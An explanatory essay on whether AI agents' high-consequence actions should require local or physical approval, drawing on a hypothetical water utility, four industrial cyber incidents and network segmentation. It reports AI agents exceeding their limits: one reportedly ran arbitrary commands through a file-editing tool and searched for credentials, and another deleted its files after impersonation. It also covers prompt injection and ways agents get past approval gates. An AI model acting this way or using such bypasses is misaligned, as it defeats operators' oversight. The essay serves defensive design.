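# Should high-consequence actions by AI agents require physical or local authorization?

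## AI agents, industrial control systems and three kinds of approval gate

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a payment service, a command line or a plant's control software. Most agent actions do little harm if they go wrong. A *high-consequence action* is one that would cause large harm that is hard to undo. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, which holds the action until a person, or sometimes another program, permits it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

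Both halves of that definition matter in deciding which actions need a gate. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents and gives four examples of actions that need explicit human confirmation: sending emails, committing code, deploying services and transferring funds. A large transfer to a stranger's account would count as high-consequence here, but a code commit rarely would, because it is usually easy to reverse.

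### From a tool call to an effect

A language model by itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The program hosting the model describes the available tools, and the model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host then executes the call and returns the result, which can influence the model's next call. The execution produces the effect in the world, so a gate has to come before it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) separates checks that run before an action and can stop it from later checks on the logs, which can only flag it.

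There are several places to put the earlier kind of check. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, lists four:

- a wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own program;
- a gateway in front of a tool server;
- a proxy on the agent's network path;
- a hook that a coding agent runs before each call.

Later in the chain, the system that receives the agent's call can itself require approval, and finally a switch on the machine can block the action.

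According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), where a check is enforced determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. A wrapper around a "set dose" tool can inspect every argument of a call, but it covers only calls that go through that tool. An agent that also has a command line could write a script that addresses the pump's controller directly, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* says that agents able to run code can in principle get around any layer that intercepts their calls. A switch on the controller would block the script's commands too, but it wouldn't show what the change is for.

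A gate also needs a rule for when no answer arrives. A fail-closed gate refuses the action, while a fail-open gate lets it proceed, perhaps with an alert. Oathpost, the checking system Shaw built and tested, fails open by default. An integer argument of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more made its coding-agent hook fail before it checked the policy. In a fail-open session the call then went ahead, and the only sign was an increase in a counter of missing records. This is one defect in one system still under development, but because the agent chooses the arguments, it could get past the check by supplying a single large number.

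### The parts of an industrial control system

*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. This account follows the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute.

A control loop begins with a *sensor*, which measures a physical property such as the acidity of water in a pipe. The reading goes to a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or breakers. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and adjusts the pump. Operators follow the process on an *operator screen*, where they can also change set points. The PLC's program comes from an *engineering workstation*, a computer with software for writing control code and loading it into the controller. Many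 PLCs have a key switch that controls whether new code can be loaded. NIST advises leaving the keys of PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. This precaution is directly relevant to TRITON, an attack on a plant's safety controllers.

The last part, the *safety instrumented system* (SIS), is a separate controller that shuts down a process that becomes dangerous. It has its own sensors and logic, and often no connection to the main control system, although some newer designs link the two. An SIS responds to hazards that engineers identified in advance, and it acts without anyone's permission once the process crosses a threshold, so it is not an approval gate.

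Control loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, so no person can approve each correction a PLC makes to a pump. A gate has to apply to the things that change rarely: the set point, the permitted range around it, and the code. These differ in how much damage a bad change can do. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can turn access to a PLC into lasting physical effects, notes that a valid write to a controller may be irrelevant to the process, or that the control logic may overwrite it. The existing logic therefore gives some protection against a stray value, but none against a change to the logic itself.

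Plant owners also rely on *segmentation*, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them, so that a compromised office computer cannot reach a PLC. Language models typically run on the business network, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies. The agencies want operators to limit active AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

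Researchers have nonetheless been trying language models in control roles for some years. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reviews work in which GPT-4 matched purpose-trained controllers at regulating a building's temperature, and a system that turned plain-language descriptions into PLC programs. The vendor Xylem Vue also promotes agents to water utilities in an October 2026 statement, *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* (Water Online).

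### An example: the agent at a small water utility

Consider an invented but ordinary case. A small utility treats water for a town and adds sodium hydroxide to make it less acidic. One PLC runs the dosing pump. One operator works at the plant by day; at night it runs unattended, with someone on call. The utility has given an AI agent three powers:

1. It can read the sensors.
2. It can adjust chemical dosing, by sending a new set point to the PLC.
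3. It can propose changes to the PLC's code, which an engineer would then load from the engineering workstation.

The agent also reads maintenance tickets and bulletins from equipment suppliers, because it needs them to be useful.

Reading sensors poses almost no risk to the equipment. A small dosing change is routine, and the operator can reverse it, but nobody can recall water that has already left the plant. Purdue cyberTAP's *Securing Mr. Roboto* (2021) recounts how the sodium hydroxide setting at Oldsmar, Florida, rose a hundredfold in February 2021 before an operator noticed and stopped it. Whether an outsider made that change has since been disputed, but either way a single setting permitted an error of that size. A code change could be worse than a dosing change because it persists and could remove the limit that would have caught a bad dose.

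This agent already has a lot of authority by the agencies' standard, because its second power comes close to a safety decision. NIST associates the safety instrumented system (SIS) mainly with chemical, refinery and nuclear plants, so a waterworks this small may have only a simple cut-off on the pump, or none at all.

### Local, out-of-band and physical

People use "human approval" for arrangements that protect against quite different things. Three properties are worth keeping apart.

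*Local authorization* is approval that a person can give only at the site of the affected equipment or system. An operator beside the dosing pump can see that a colleague has the housing open or that the tank is nearly empty, and can check the acidity with a handheld meter.

*Out-of-band approval* travels through a device or channel that the requesting agent cannot read or operate. Kodathala and colleagues define an agent's reach broadly, to include its memory, every tool it can call, every output it reads, the chat it shares with its user, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. A channel that looks separate may therefore still be within the agent's reach. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital wallet whose owner must enter an emailed code to raise an agent's spending cap. An agent with access to the owner's inbox can read the code and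 raise its own cap.

A *physical gate* is a switch, key or interlock that someone must set by hand before the action can go ahead. Its strength is that it cannot be set over the network. Breckenridge and colleagues assume this in their analysis, but note that a determined person could fit motors or sensors to the device and so let the agent perform the physical step.

None of these properties guarantees another. If the utility's manager approves a dosing change on her phone at home, the approval is out-of-band because the agent cannot answer for her, but it is not local because she cannot see the pump. If the operator instead has to type "yes" into the agent's own chat, which accepts answers only from a terminal at the plant, the approval is local but not out-of-band, because the agent can write to the same chat. Kodathala and colleagues cite a related case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week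 red-team study. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

The key switch on the PLC is a different kind of gate, a physical one. Most physical gates are local because the switch is usually on the machine, but a key on a panel in the town office could also enable a pumping station across the valley. Turning the key doesn't authorize a particular change. When an engineer turns it to load a program she has reviewed, the PLC will also accept other programs until she turns it back.

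*Effect binding* is missing there. It ties an approval to one exact action, so that the approval is void for any other. An approval bound to a dose of 11 milligrams per litre cannot authorize a dose of 110. Binding helps only if the approver knows what she is agreeing to, which requires a *trusted display*, a screen whose content the agent cannot alter or imitate. If the agent writes the description on the screen, the call she authorizes may differ from what she reads.

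*Attestation* is signed evidence from a device's maker about where a cryptographic key is held and how it is protected. Here the key is the secret number a phone uses to sign an approval, and attestation lets the receiving system confirm that the key is in the phone's protected hardware and not in a file that the agent could copy. Attestation is part of the formal conditions for secure approval that Breckenridge and colleagues prove. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in an approver's attention as requests accumulate, and it can defeat a gate even if the gate has no technical flaws.

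### Four failures a gate might stop

The simplest failure is *agent error*, as when the agent misreads a unit or fabricates a sensor value and requests ten times the right dose. A gate catches this if the approver can judge the request independently. An operator who sees only the agent's summary of the readings will probably repeat its mistake, so CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

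In a *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it from its user's task. At the utility, the hidden text might sit in a supplier's bulletin. The resulting call would carry the agent's genuine credentials, so a check on identity alone would pass it. Surapani and colleagues point out more generally that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that anyone authorized that action for that task. An approver who sees the actual call might notice that nobody asked for it.

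In the third case nobody has tampered with anything, and *the agent pursues ends its user did not set*. Unlike a merely mistaken agent, it may look for a way around the gate. Breckenridge and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that one early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview used a tool meant only for editing files to run arbitrary commands, and that others searched low-level process data for credentials. A gate that depends on the agent leaving some file or password alone offers little protection against such behaviour.

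The last failure is *an intruder using the agent's access*. *Agents of Chaos* describes another case, in which someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. The intruder didn't need to know how to operate the underlying systems, because the agent already had the permissions. Similarly, anyone who persuades or takes over the utility's agent can set the dose.

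An approval gate can work without anyone identifying which of these has happened. Kodathala and colleagues design for the worst case, an agent that chooses every call and every word of explanation with hostile intent. An approval that withstands such an agent will also withstand injection and impersonation. Error is a partial exception. The gate protects against an honest mistake only through the approver's judgement, because keeping the agent away from the approve button does not prevent one.

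None of the gates described here can correct that judgement. If a person knowingly approves a harmful action that the screen shows truthfully, the action will go through, and Kodathala and colleagues place this case outside what their design can address. The same is true if an engineer approves a faulty PLC program in good faith because she cannot spot the fault. A gate also cannot stop an action that the rules allow without approval. If the utility requires approval only for dosing changes above 10 per cent, an agent can make a series of 9 per cent changes without triggering a gate that considers each request separately. Finally, a gate responds only to requests, so it cannot help when the acidity drifts and the agent fails to raise the dose or alert anyone.

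## Industrial incidents in which intruders used remote access

A pump or breaker that receives a well-formed command over a network will usually carry it out, whoever sent it. An intruder with stolen access is therefore in much the same position as an AI agent that has the same access legitimately but issues harmful commands, and plant operators have had to deal with intruders since at least 2000. None of the four cases here involved an AI agent, but they allow a rough test of local authorization. The test is how much of the harm would still have happened if the equipment had not carried out these commands until someone standing beside it approved them.

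### Maroochy Shire, Australia, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a rural district about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, ran 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each station took start and stop commands by radio and sent alarms back to a control centre. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, reconstruct from the court record how Vitek Boden interfered with this system. Boden had supervised its installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. He then asked the council for a job, but it turned him down.

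Boden gained access from his car, using a laptop with the contractor's configuration software, a two-way radio tuned to the system's frequencies, and a station computer that belonged to Hunter Watertech. He gave that computer the number of a real pumping station, so the rest of the system accepted its messages as genuine. Abrams and Weiss found that the system had no cyber security defences. By their count, he drove around issuing commands on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April 2000.

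Pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the control centre, and the central computer lost contact with some stations. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the case, the worst result came on 26 March, when about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed, ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and entered a tidal canal. The spill was only about 2 per cent of the district's average daily sewage flow, but an environmental official said that marine life died and the creek turned black. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars on repairs, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than 500,000.

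Very little limited the damage. The council first suspected a faulty installation, and because nothing logged the radio traffic, the engineers could do little more than reinstall and check the software. A Hunter Watertech investigator then began recording every message. He noticed that the bad ones seemed to come from pumping station 14, which was working normally, so he gave the real station a new number, which meant that any message still labeled 14 had to be false. On 16 March he blocked the intruder's messages for a while, but then he lost his own connection to the network, and the intruder returned under another number. The council sent crews to run pumps by hand, but the March overflow still happened. The attack ended only when police searched Boden's car on the night of 23 April, about an hour after he had disabled the alarms at four stations. Idaho National Laboratory notes that faults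 did not return to their normal level until October.

A jury found Boden guilty on 30 counts, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in part in May 2002, setting aside six convictions but leaving the sentence unchanged, according to the official record at Queensland Judgments. Abrams and Weiss incorrectly list the appeal as rejected. The figure of 46 occasions is therefore an estimate of his activity and exceeds the number of offences the courts upheld.

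Local authorization for every radio command would have stopped Boden, but it would also have made the radio system pointless. Pumps at 142 stations start and stop all day, and a station may overflow while waiting for someone to arrive and approve a start. A better rule for this case would require local authorization only for changing a station's operating settings or switching off its alarms. Much of what Boden did was of this kind, and engineers should rarely need to do either once a system is installed. If the station computers had accepted such changes only from someone at the cabinet, he would have had to break into the stations one by one.

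Boden could still have sent false stop commands in another station's name. A check on the sender's identity might have blocked these, but his equipment belonged to the contractor and could have passed the check until someone revoked its authorization. Abrams and Weiss conclude that an adversary with Boden's knowledge might have defeated even adequate controls.

### Ukraine, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, dispatchers at a Ukrainian electricity distributor saw their cursors move by themselves as intruders opened breakers. The intruders struck three distributors within about half an hour of each other and cut power to some 225,000 customers. The main official account is ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, joined an American team that interviewed staff at six Ukrainian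 organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence. Analysts from SANS, a security training institute, saw some of that evidence privately and worked with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) agrees with the official account that outsiders caused the outage by operating the control systems directly.

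The intruders used those systems much as the dispatchers did. Months earlier, they had collected staff passwords, probably after employees opened emailed Office documents that carried malware. They used the passwords to enter the control networks through the companies' VPNs (encrypted connections for remote users), which apparently did not require a second proof of identity.

In a longer version of its alert, at first restricted to industry, ICS-CERT describes two ways the intruders then reached the breakers. In most cases they used remote-access software already on a dispatcher's workstation to take it over, and disabled the keyboard and mouse so that the dispatcher could only watch. In others they ran the operator software themselves and sent commands over the VPN directly to the server that controls the breakers. ICS-CERT reports malicious commands at more than 50 substations. SANS and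 E-ISAC count at least 27 substations that went offline and think the true number was probably higher, which it must have been, since their summary lists 30 at one company.

The intruders also tried to slow the repair. They corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of the converters that carried commands to the substations, so dispatchers could not close the breakers remotely, even from a clean computer. They wiped workstations, changed passwords and scheduled shutdowns of the backup power supplies at some data centres. One company's call centre received thousands of bogus calls.

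Staff restored supply by driving to the substations and operating the breakers by hand. A companion report on the attack by Idaho National Laboratory says this took up to six hours, and that more than two months later the companies were still running the substations that way. The companies had no plan for such an event. ICS-CERT credits the quick recovery to their experience of manual operation, and adds that US utilities, which rely more on automation, would need a proper plan. A company would presumably need one too if it had let an AI agent do its switching for some years and no longer had staff who remembered how.

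Manual operation worked in Ukraine but fell short at Maroochy, probably largely because the equipment was different. A breaker stays closed once someone closes it, and the Ukrainian operators had taken their control systems offline, so nobody could reopen it remotely. A sewage pump needs attention for as long as sewage arrives, and Boden kept sending commands for weeks.

Whether local authorization would have prevented the blackout depends on how "local" is defined. SANS and E-ISAC note that an intruder on a dispatcher's workstation was "physically remote", but the computer processed the intruder's input as local. A rule that accepted breaker commands only from control-room workstations would therefore have let most of these commands through. A confirmation box on the same screen would have let them through too, because the intruder controlled the mouse. SANS and E-ISAC suggest requiring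 the operator to confirm, but they expect attackers to respond by sending commands directly to the control system. At one of the three companies, the intruders had already bypassed the workstations.

A physical switch in the control room that a dispatcher had to turn before any breaker command could leave the building would have worked better. The intruders could not have turned it, and it would have blocked both of their routes as long as it sat between the server and the substations. It would have failed if the dispatchers had left it on all day for convenience, which is roughly what happened to the key switch in the TRITON attack. Requiring a person at each substation would have prevented that failure, but the companies would have had to operate permanently as they did for the two months after the attack.

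ICS-CERT proposes an intermediate measure, in which the plant's operators control each remote session and limit its length. The proposal is modeled on "lock out, tag out", the procedure by which maintenance workers lock a machine off before they reach into it. This would have reduced the hours in which a stolen password was useful, though an intruder could still have waited for a session to open.

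Firmware updates are an easier case because they are rare enough for an engineer to make on a site visit. The ruined converters allowed authorised users to update their firmware remotely, and ICS-CERT thinks the intruders may have used stolen credentials to do so. A hand-set switch on each converter to block remote updates would have preserved the remote control that the companies lost, though it would not have prevented that afternoon's blackout.

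Monitoring might also have caught the intrusion before it reached the breakers. In one case the intruders began by creating new accounts with special privileges, weeks before the attack. Only one of the six organisations followed ICS-CERT's recommended monitoring practices, and it was not among the three that lost power, though with so few organisations that could easily be chance.

### Oldsmar, Florida, 2021

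The waterworks agent described earlier can change a chemical dose, and Oldsmar is the best-known case of such a change going wrong. In the first public account, given in February 2021, the county sheriff said an operator at the town's water plant saw someone move his mouse pointer through TeamViewer, a remote-control program. A brief connection that morning had not worried the operator because supervisors routinely used the program. In the afternoon, someone moved the pointer through the controls for a few minutes and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately reversed the change. The sheriff said the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers, and that other checks would have caught the change before then.

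Al Braithwaite, who was Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" in a 2023 talk to public administrators. He said that investigators had found no sign of outside access, and that the employee credited with catching the change had probably made it himself by banging on his keyboard.

The FBI has changed its wording, though it has not gone that far. In a joint advisory in February 2021, it attributed the change to "unidentified cyber actors" who had gained unauthorized access to the control system. In 2023 it said its investigation "was not able to confirm" that a targeted cyber intrusion had set off the incident.

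These two later statements are compatible, but Braithwaite's is stronger. A failure to confirm an intrusion could mean that there was none, or that there was one and the plant kept poor logs. The public evidence doesn't show which is true.

A physical gate could have helped whether an outsider or the operator made the change. If an outsider made it, requiring someone to press a button beside the dosing pump would have stopped it. A prompt on the operator's screen would not have, since TeamViewer gave the outsider access to that same screen. If the operator made the change by accident, local authorization alone would have added little, because he was already on site and would have been the person to approve it. Requiring him to turn a key could still have helped, since someone who hits a keyboard by mistake is unlikely to turn a key by mistake as well.

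A fixed upper limit in the PLC would have worked under either account and cost almost nothing. Under ordinary conditions, the water never needs more than a hundred times the usual dose. Physical or local authorization should then be required to change that limit.

### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

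The intruders targeted the substations that connect each farm to the grid, which normally have no staff. Every substation had a firewall that also accepted VPN logins from the internet without a second proof of identity. CERT Polska says that companies in this industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the intruders access to several. Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had default passwords.

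Most of the farms used the same make of remote terminal unit, the device that reports to the grid operator and relays its commands. The intruders loaded corrupted firmware onto these units, which made them restart endlessly. They deleted the files on units of another make. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. They wiped some of the computers that ran the operator screens. They also reset the devices that link older equipment to the network and gave them unreachable addresses to delay repairs.

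The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating because their turbines and panels could run without the ruined terminal units, which handled communication and supervision. This was not the result of a safeguard. CERT Polska judges that the intruders had enough access to put generation at risk too, although the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped supplying power.

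At the large heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, the intruders tried to destroy data. Someone, possibly the same group, had been exploring the plant's network since March. On 29 December the intruders used a Windows feature that pushes settings to every computer in an organisation to launch a wiper, a program that destroys files. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines when it began to alter decoy files. It would have made sense to require approval earlier, when one account pushed a new program to every machine at once, because nobody could sensibly approve each file deletion in person. Approval on a separate device would have worked as well for that step as local approval.

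A second, smaller plant suffered an actual shutdown. It supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, and its owner at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance there. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) came out in August, after an investigation that had to work backwards from the damage. The intruders had started from one of the wind farms:

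1. The farm's substation had a cellular router with a SIM card for a private mobile network, which the grid operator used to communicate with such sites. The intruders logged in to the router from the farm's network.
2. A misconfiguration let any device on the private network connect to any other. The intruders scanned it and found a PLC at the heat and power plant.
3. The PLC's administrator account still had its default password, and the PLC could reach the rest of the plant's control network.

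The intruders got in through a private mobile network. Once inside, they spent about a week looking around and tried unsuccessfully to log in to the plant's own firewall. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, and found the same misconfiguration to be common in Poland.

On the morning of 29 December the intruders switched several of the plant's PLCs to STOP and set a password that prevented the operators from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators began recovery while the intruders were still in the network, resetting the controllers to their factory state and reloading the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

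A requirement for local approval of firmware would have stopped the most common kind of damage at the farms. The manufacturer's newer firmware could verify an update's digital signature before accepting it, but no site had turned this check on, and CERT Polska notes that a flaw would have let an intruder bypass it anyway. A hand-set switch that physically blocks updates would not have had that flaw, although owners who leave default passwords in place may well leave the switch set to allow updates. The switch would not have prevented the file deletions unless it also blocked administrator logins.

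Simpler measures would have helped a lot. Where the password on an operator-screen computer had been changed from the usual one, the intruders failed to guess it and left the machine undamaged. This comparison within a single attack is probably the best evidence for a particular defence in any of the four cases.

At the smaller plant, the test gives a mixed result. Operators seldom change a controller's password, so a controller could reasonably require someone at the cabinet to approve the change. With that rule, the staff could have restarted the PLCs without wiping them. Requiring approval for the stop command is harder to justify, because stopping is often the safe response to trouble and the requirement could itself cause harm. Contractors were also working on the equipment that morning, so a switch might well have been in the position that allows changes.

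### Limits of the evidence

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how much local authorization would help in general. All of them were recorded as remote attacks, so requiring someone to be present was bound to seem effective against them. They provide little evidence of how often people on site cause harm, by mistake or on purpose. Oldsmar may be an example of this, and it was recorded only because people first took it for an intrusion.

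There are also very few cases to choose from. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020), by an American engineering committee, covers 15 incidents and notes that no comprehensive public compilation existed. The committee considered only malicious incidents that were disclosed and documented. SANS and E-ISAC remark that victims very rarely publish their logs. In Poland, the intruders erased many records, and the smaller plant's operators lost more when they reset their controllers.

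Misdiagnosis distorts the record of attacks, both by hiding real ones and by adding false ones. Staff at Maroochy and at the smaller Polish plant mistook attacks for engineering faults. CERT Polska learned of the Polish case only because the owner reported the stoppage for information, and it investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. The SANS analysts were sceptical of the first Ukrainian reports because, in their experience, companies often blame ordinary failures on malware that happens to be on the network.

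Nor does anyone count the harm that remote access prevents. There is no incident report when a dispatcher isolates a fallen power line from the control room, or an engineer restarts a pump from home before the tank overflows. Maroochy provides some evidence of what can happen without remote control. When the council's central computer lost control, technicians had to travel from station to station, "at great inconvenience and expense" in Abrams and Weiss's words, and sewage still escaped. The four cases can therefore help us judge which commands a local gate would have blocked, but not whether a utility would suffer less harm overall if it put such a gate on all of them.

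## Separating control networks and limiting what crosses the boundary

In Ukraine and Poland, intruders reached the equipment over connections the owners had set up for ordinary work. Segmentation reduces the number of such connections and adds checks to the rest. Unlike an approval gate, it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of action. An AI agent with no route to the dosing pump cannot change the dose, whatever it has read or concluded. But people usually want some route, and one can exist without anyone knowing about it.

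### One command from the office to the pump

Engineers usually describe a segmented plant with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and an industry group at Purdue University developed around 1990. It sorts computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. Its purpose was to organise factory automation, but the borders between levels later proved convenient places for firewalls. Plants differ in the details, but the small waterworks might look like this:

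| Level | Function | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Physical process | Dosing pump, acidity sensor |
| 1 | Control | PLC |
| 2 | Supervision | Operator screen |
| 3 | Site operations | Engineering workstation, database of past readings |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone | Intermediate host, copy of the database |
| 4 and 5 | Business network and internet | Office computers, email, the AI agent |

The buffer zone, often called a demilitarized zone or DMZ, has a half number because engineers added it to the model later.

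Suppose that an engineer in the town office wants to raise the dose from 10 to 11 milligrams per litre. In a well-segmented plant, her command would travel as follows:

1. She asks for remote access, and the operator on duty opens a session for one hour. At other times the firewalls refuse her connection.
2. Her computer connects to a *jump host*, a specially secured computer in the buffer zone. The outer firewall lets office computers reach this machine and nothing beyond it. She logs in with an account that works only for the plant, and gives a second proof of identity.
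3. Her connection ends at the jump host, which opens a new one to the operator software. The inner firewall accepts connections to that software only from the jump host.
4. She enters the new set point, and the operator software sends it to the PLC.
5. When the hour is up the session closes, and a recording of it remains.

This route follows CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which strongly recommends a jump host as the only entry point for remote access. It would have made the Ukrainian attack harder, since the attackers apparently needed only a stolen password to enter the control networks.

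The route has a gap at the last step. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA, so a typical PLC will accept a command from any machine that can reach it. All the checks happen earlier and cover only who is connecting and when. Nothing limits the session to the change from 10 to 11, so the engineer could send a hundred other commands in the same hour. Malware on her office computer could also enter commands in her session.

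### A link that works in one direction

If the office only needs to see readings, the plant can do without an inbound route. A *data diode* is a network link that can physically carry data only one way. In the common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant end and only a light detector at the office end, so the office equipment cannot send a signal back.

Ordinary network software doesn't work over such a link, because the sender expects the receiver to confirm that each piece of data arrived. Owners therefore put a server on each side. The plant-side server collects readings from the database and transmits them without waiting for an answer, usually with some repetition in case data is lost. The office-side server maintains a copy of the database from this stream, and office staff query the copy. If someone in the office tries to send a new set point, it stops at the office-side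 server.

A firewall that permits only outbound connections provides much weaker protection than a diode. Once a plant computer opens an outside connection, replies come back over it, and a reply can contain an instruction. If a program at the plant asks an outside server every minute for a recommended dose and applies the answer, the outside server controls the dose. A firewall's rules are also software settings that an administrator can get wrong or an intruder can change, whereas reversing a diode requires different hardware.

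The diode also blocks helpful commands. The on-call engineer can see from home that the acidity is drifting, but she has to drive to the plant to do anything about it. Software updates have to arrive some other way. The diode protects only the connection it sits on, so a cellular modem elsewhere in the plant would make it largely pointless.

### What the main rules require

The IEC 62443 series, the main international standards for industrial security, uses *zones* and *conduits* in place of fixed levels. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is the set of connections between zones. After a risk assessment, the owner has to put business, control and safety systems in separate zones. The owner then sets a target security level for each zone, from 1 to 4, according to the threat it should withstand. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental or casual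 misuse, and level 4 against highly motivated attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. The standards bind an owner only if a contract or a national law adopts them.

NIST's 2023 guide to OT security (Special Publication 800-82, Revision 3), which is advisory, comes closest to the route just described. It recommends a buffer zone between the business and control networks so that no traffic passes directly between them, firewalls that block all traffic the owner has not expressly permitted, and different credentials on each side. For plants that mainly need to send data out, it describes one-way gateways.

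Power companies in North America have less choice, because CIP-005, a standard from the grid reliability organisation NERC, is mandatory and violations can lead to fines. A company must draw an electronic perimeter around its important control systems, route outside connections through identified access points, and give a reason for each kind of traffic it allows. Remote workers must use more than one proof of identity and go through an intermediate system, so that their own computers never connect directly to the protected equipment. The company must also be able to see which suppliers are connected and cut them off. These rules apply to systems with a medium or high impact on the grid. A typical wind farm would come under a lighter standard.

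CIP-005 also has a gap for AI agents. NERC's definition of interactive remote access covers access that a person starts and excludes automatic communication between systems. An agent that sends set points through a software interface arguably falls under that exclusion. The perimeter rules would still apply to it, but the requirements for an intermediate system and a second proof of identity might not.

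CISA's April 2026 guide, written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, is also advisory. *Zero trust* in its title means assuming that an intruder has already got in, and so checking every request, whichever network it comes from. Besides the jump host, CISA recommends granting privileged access only when someone needs it and for a limited time. It recommends a second proof of identity for changes to the firmware or logic of critical systems, and mentions that existing plants often use physical presence for this. It also proposes permissions for individual data points inside a PLC, so that an account could change the dose set point but not its upper limit.

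The guide calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT but warns buyers against components that rely on isolation alone for security. It also says staff must have a way in during an emergency, so even a strict boundary will have an exception built into it.

### Putting an agent behind the boundary

These rules mostly assume that a person is connecting remotely, so some need to change for AI agents.

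The agent should have its own account for anything in the plant, with credentials separate from those for its office account and the engineer's account. CISA notes that operators in some plants share privileged accounts. If an agent used one of these, the owner could not tell from the logs whether a person or the agent had made a change, and could not shut the agent out without also shutting out the operators.

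Better still, the agent would hold no plant credentials. A jump host gives its user a whole screen to work with, which suits an engineer but is far more than an agent needs to change one number. The utility could instead put a gateway in the buffer zone that holds the credentials and sends commands for the agent. The agent would send the gateway a structured request, such as "dose, 11", and have no other way in. The gateway would send the command only if the request named a permitted setting and a value within the permitted range. It could also limit the total change in a day, so that many small changes couldn't add up to a large one. Even an agent compromised by prompt injection could then make only small dose changes.

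The gateway then becomes a target, so it should be as simple as possible and should not contain a language model. It cannot detect a harmful request that stays within the limits. It can hold a request until a person approves it, but then the utility has to decide what information to show that person.

The agent needs only *a read-only feed* for its first power, reading the sensors. It can read the copy of the database in the buffer zone, which a data diode can supply. The diode gives stronger protection than a "read-only" setting on an account, which somebody can change. The agent's advice may still be untrustworthy, because a false reading or a planted comment in the log could mislead it, and it may then persuade the engineer to make a bad change herself.

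The last measure is to have *no standing inbound connection*. The agent would leave its requests in a mailbox in the buffer zone, and the plant would collect them when the operator opened a session. As with the outbound-only firewall, this helps only if somebody or something at the plant checks the requests before acting on them. The arrangement also works badly at night, when the plant runs unattended and the agent is arguably most useful. The utility could rely on the PLC's fixed logic and the on-call engineer at night, or it could let the gateway accept small changes at any hour, which would give the agent a standing connection, though a narrow one.

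### Removable media and forgotten links

An *air gap*, meaning no network connection at all, is the strictest form of segmentation. Stuxnet, the best-known industrial cyberattack, crossed one to reach the control network at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered the computer worm in 2010. It could spread on USB drives, and someone probably carried it in on one, knowingly or not. It altered the code in the PLCs so that the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds, and it showed operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it may have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges.

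A plant with no inbound connection still needs new programs and updates, so people carry them in. CISA regards removable media as a significant risk for this reason, and recommends strict access rules, regular audits and checks of digital signatures. These measures are less useful if the agent wrote the file. At the waterworks, the engineer might put the agent's proposed PLC code on a USB drive, sign it and carry it past the data diode. The signature would show that nobody had altered the file since she signed it, but not that the code was safe. The agent could therefore still influence the plant through the code, and the engineer's own review would be the only real check.

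Other routes remain because people have forgotten them or never knew about them, as with the private mobile network that led intruders to a Polish heat and power plant. Some routes need no extra cable. If the office and the plant share an account directory, an intruder who takes over the directory in the office can log in at the plant through an approved connection. CISA describes shared credentials as one way for intruders to move into OT networks, and therefore recommends keeping the two directories entirely separate.

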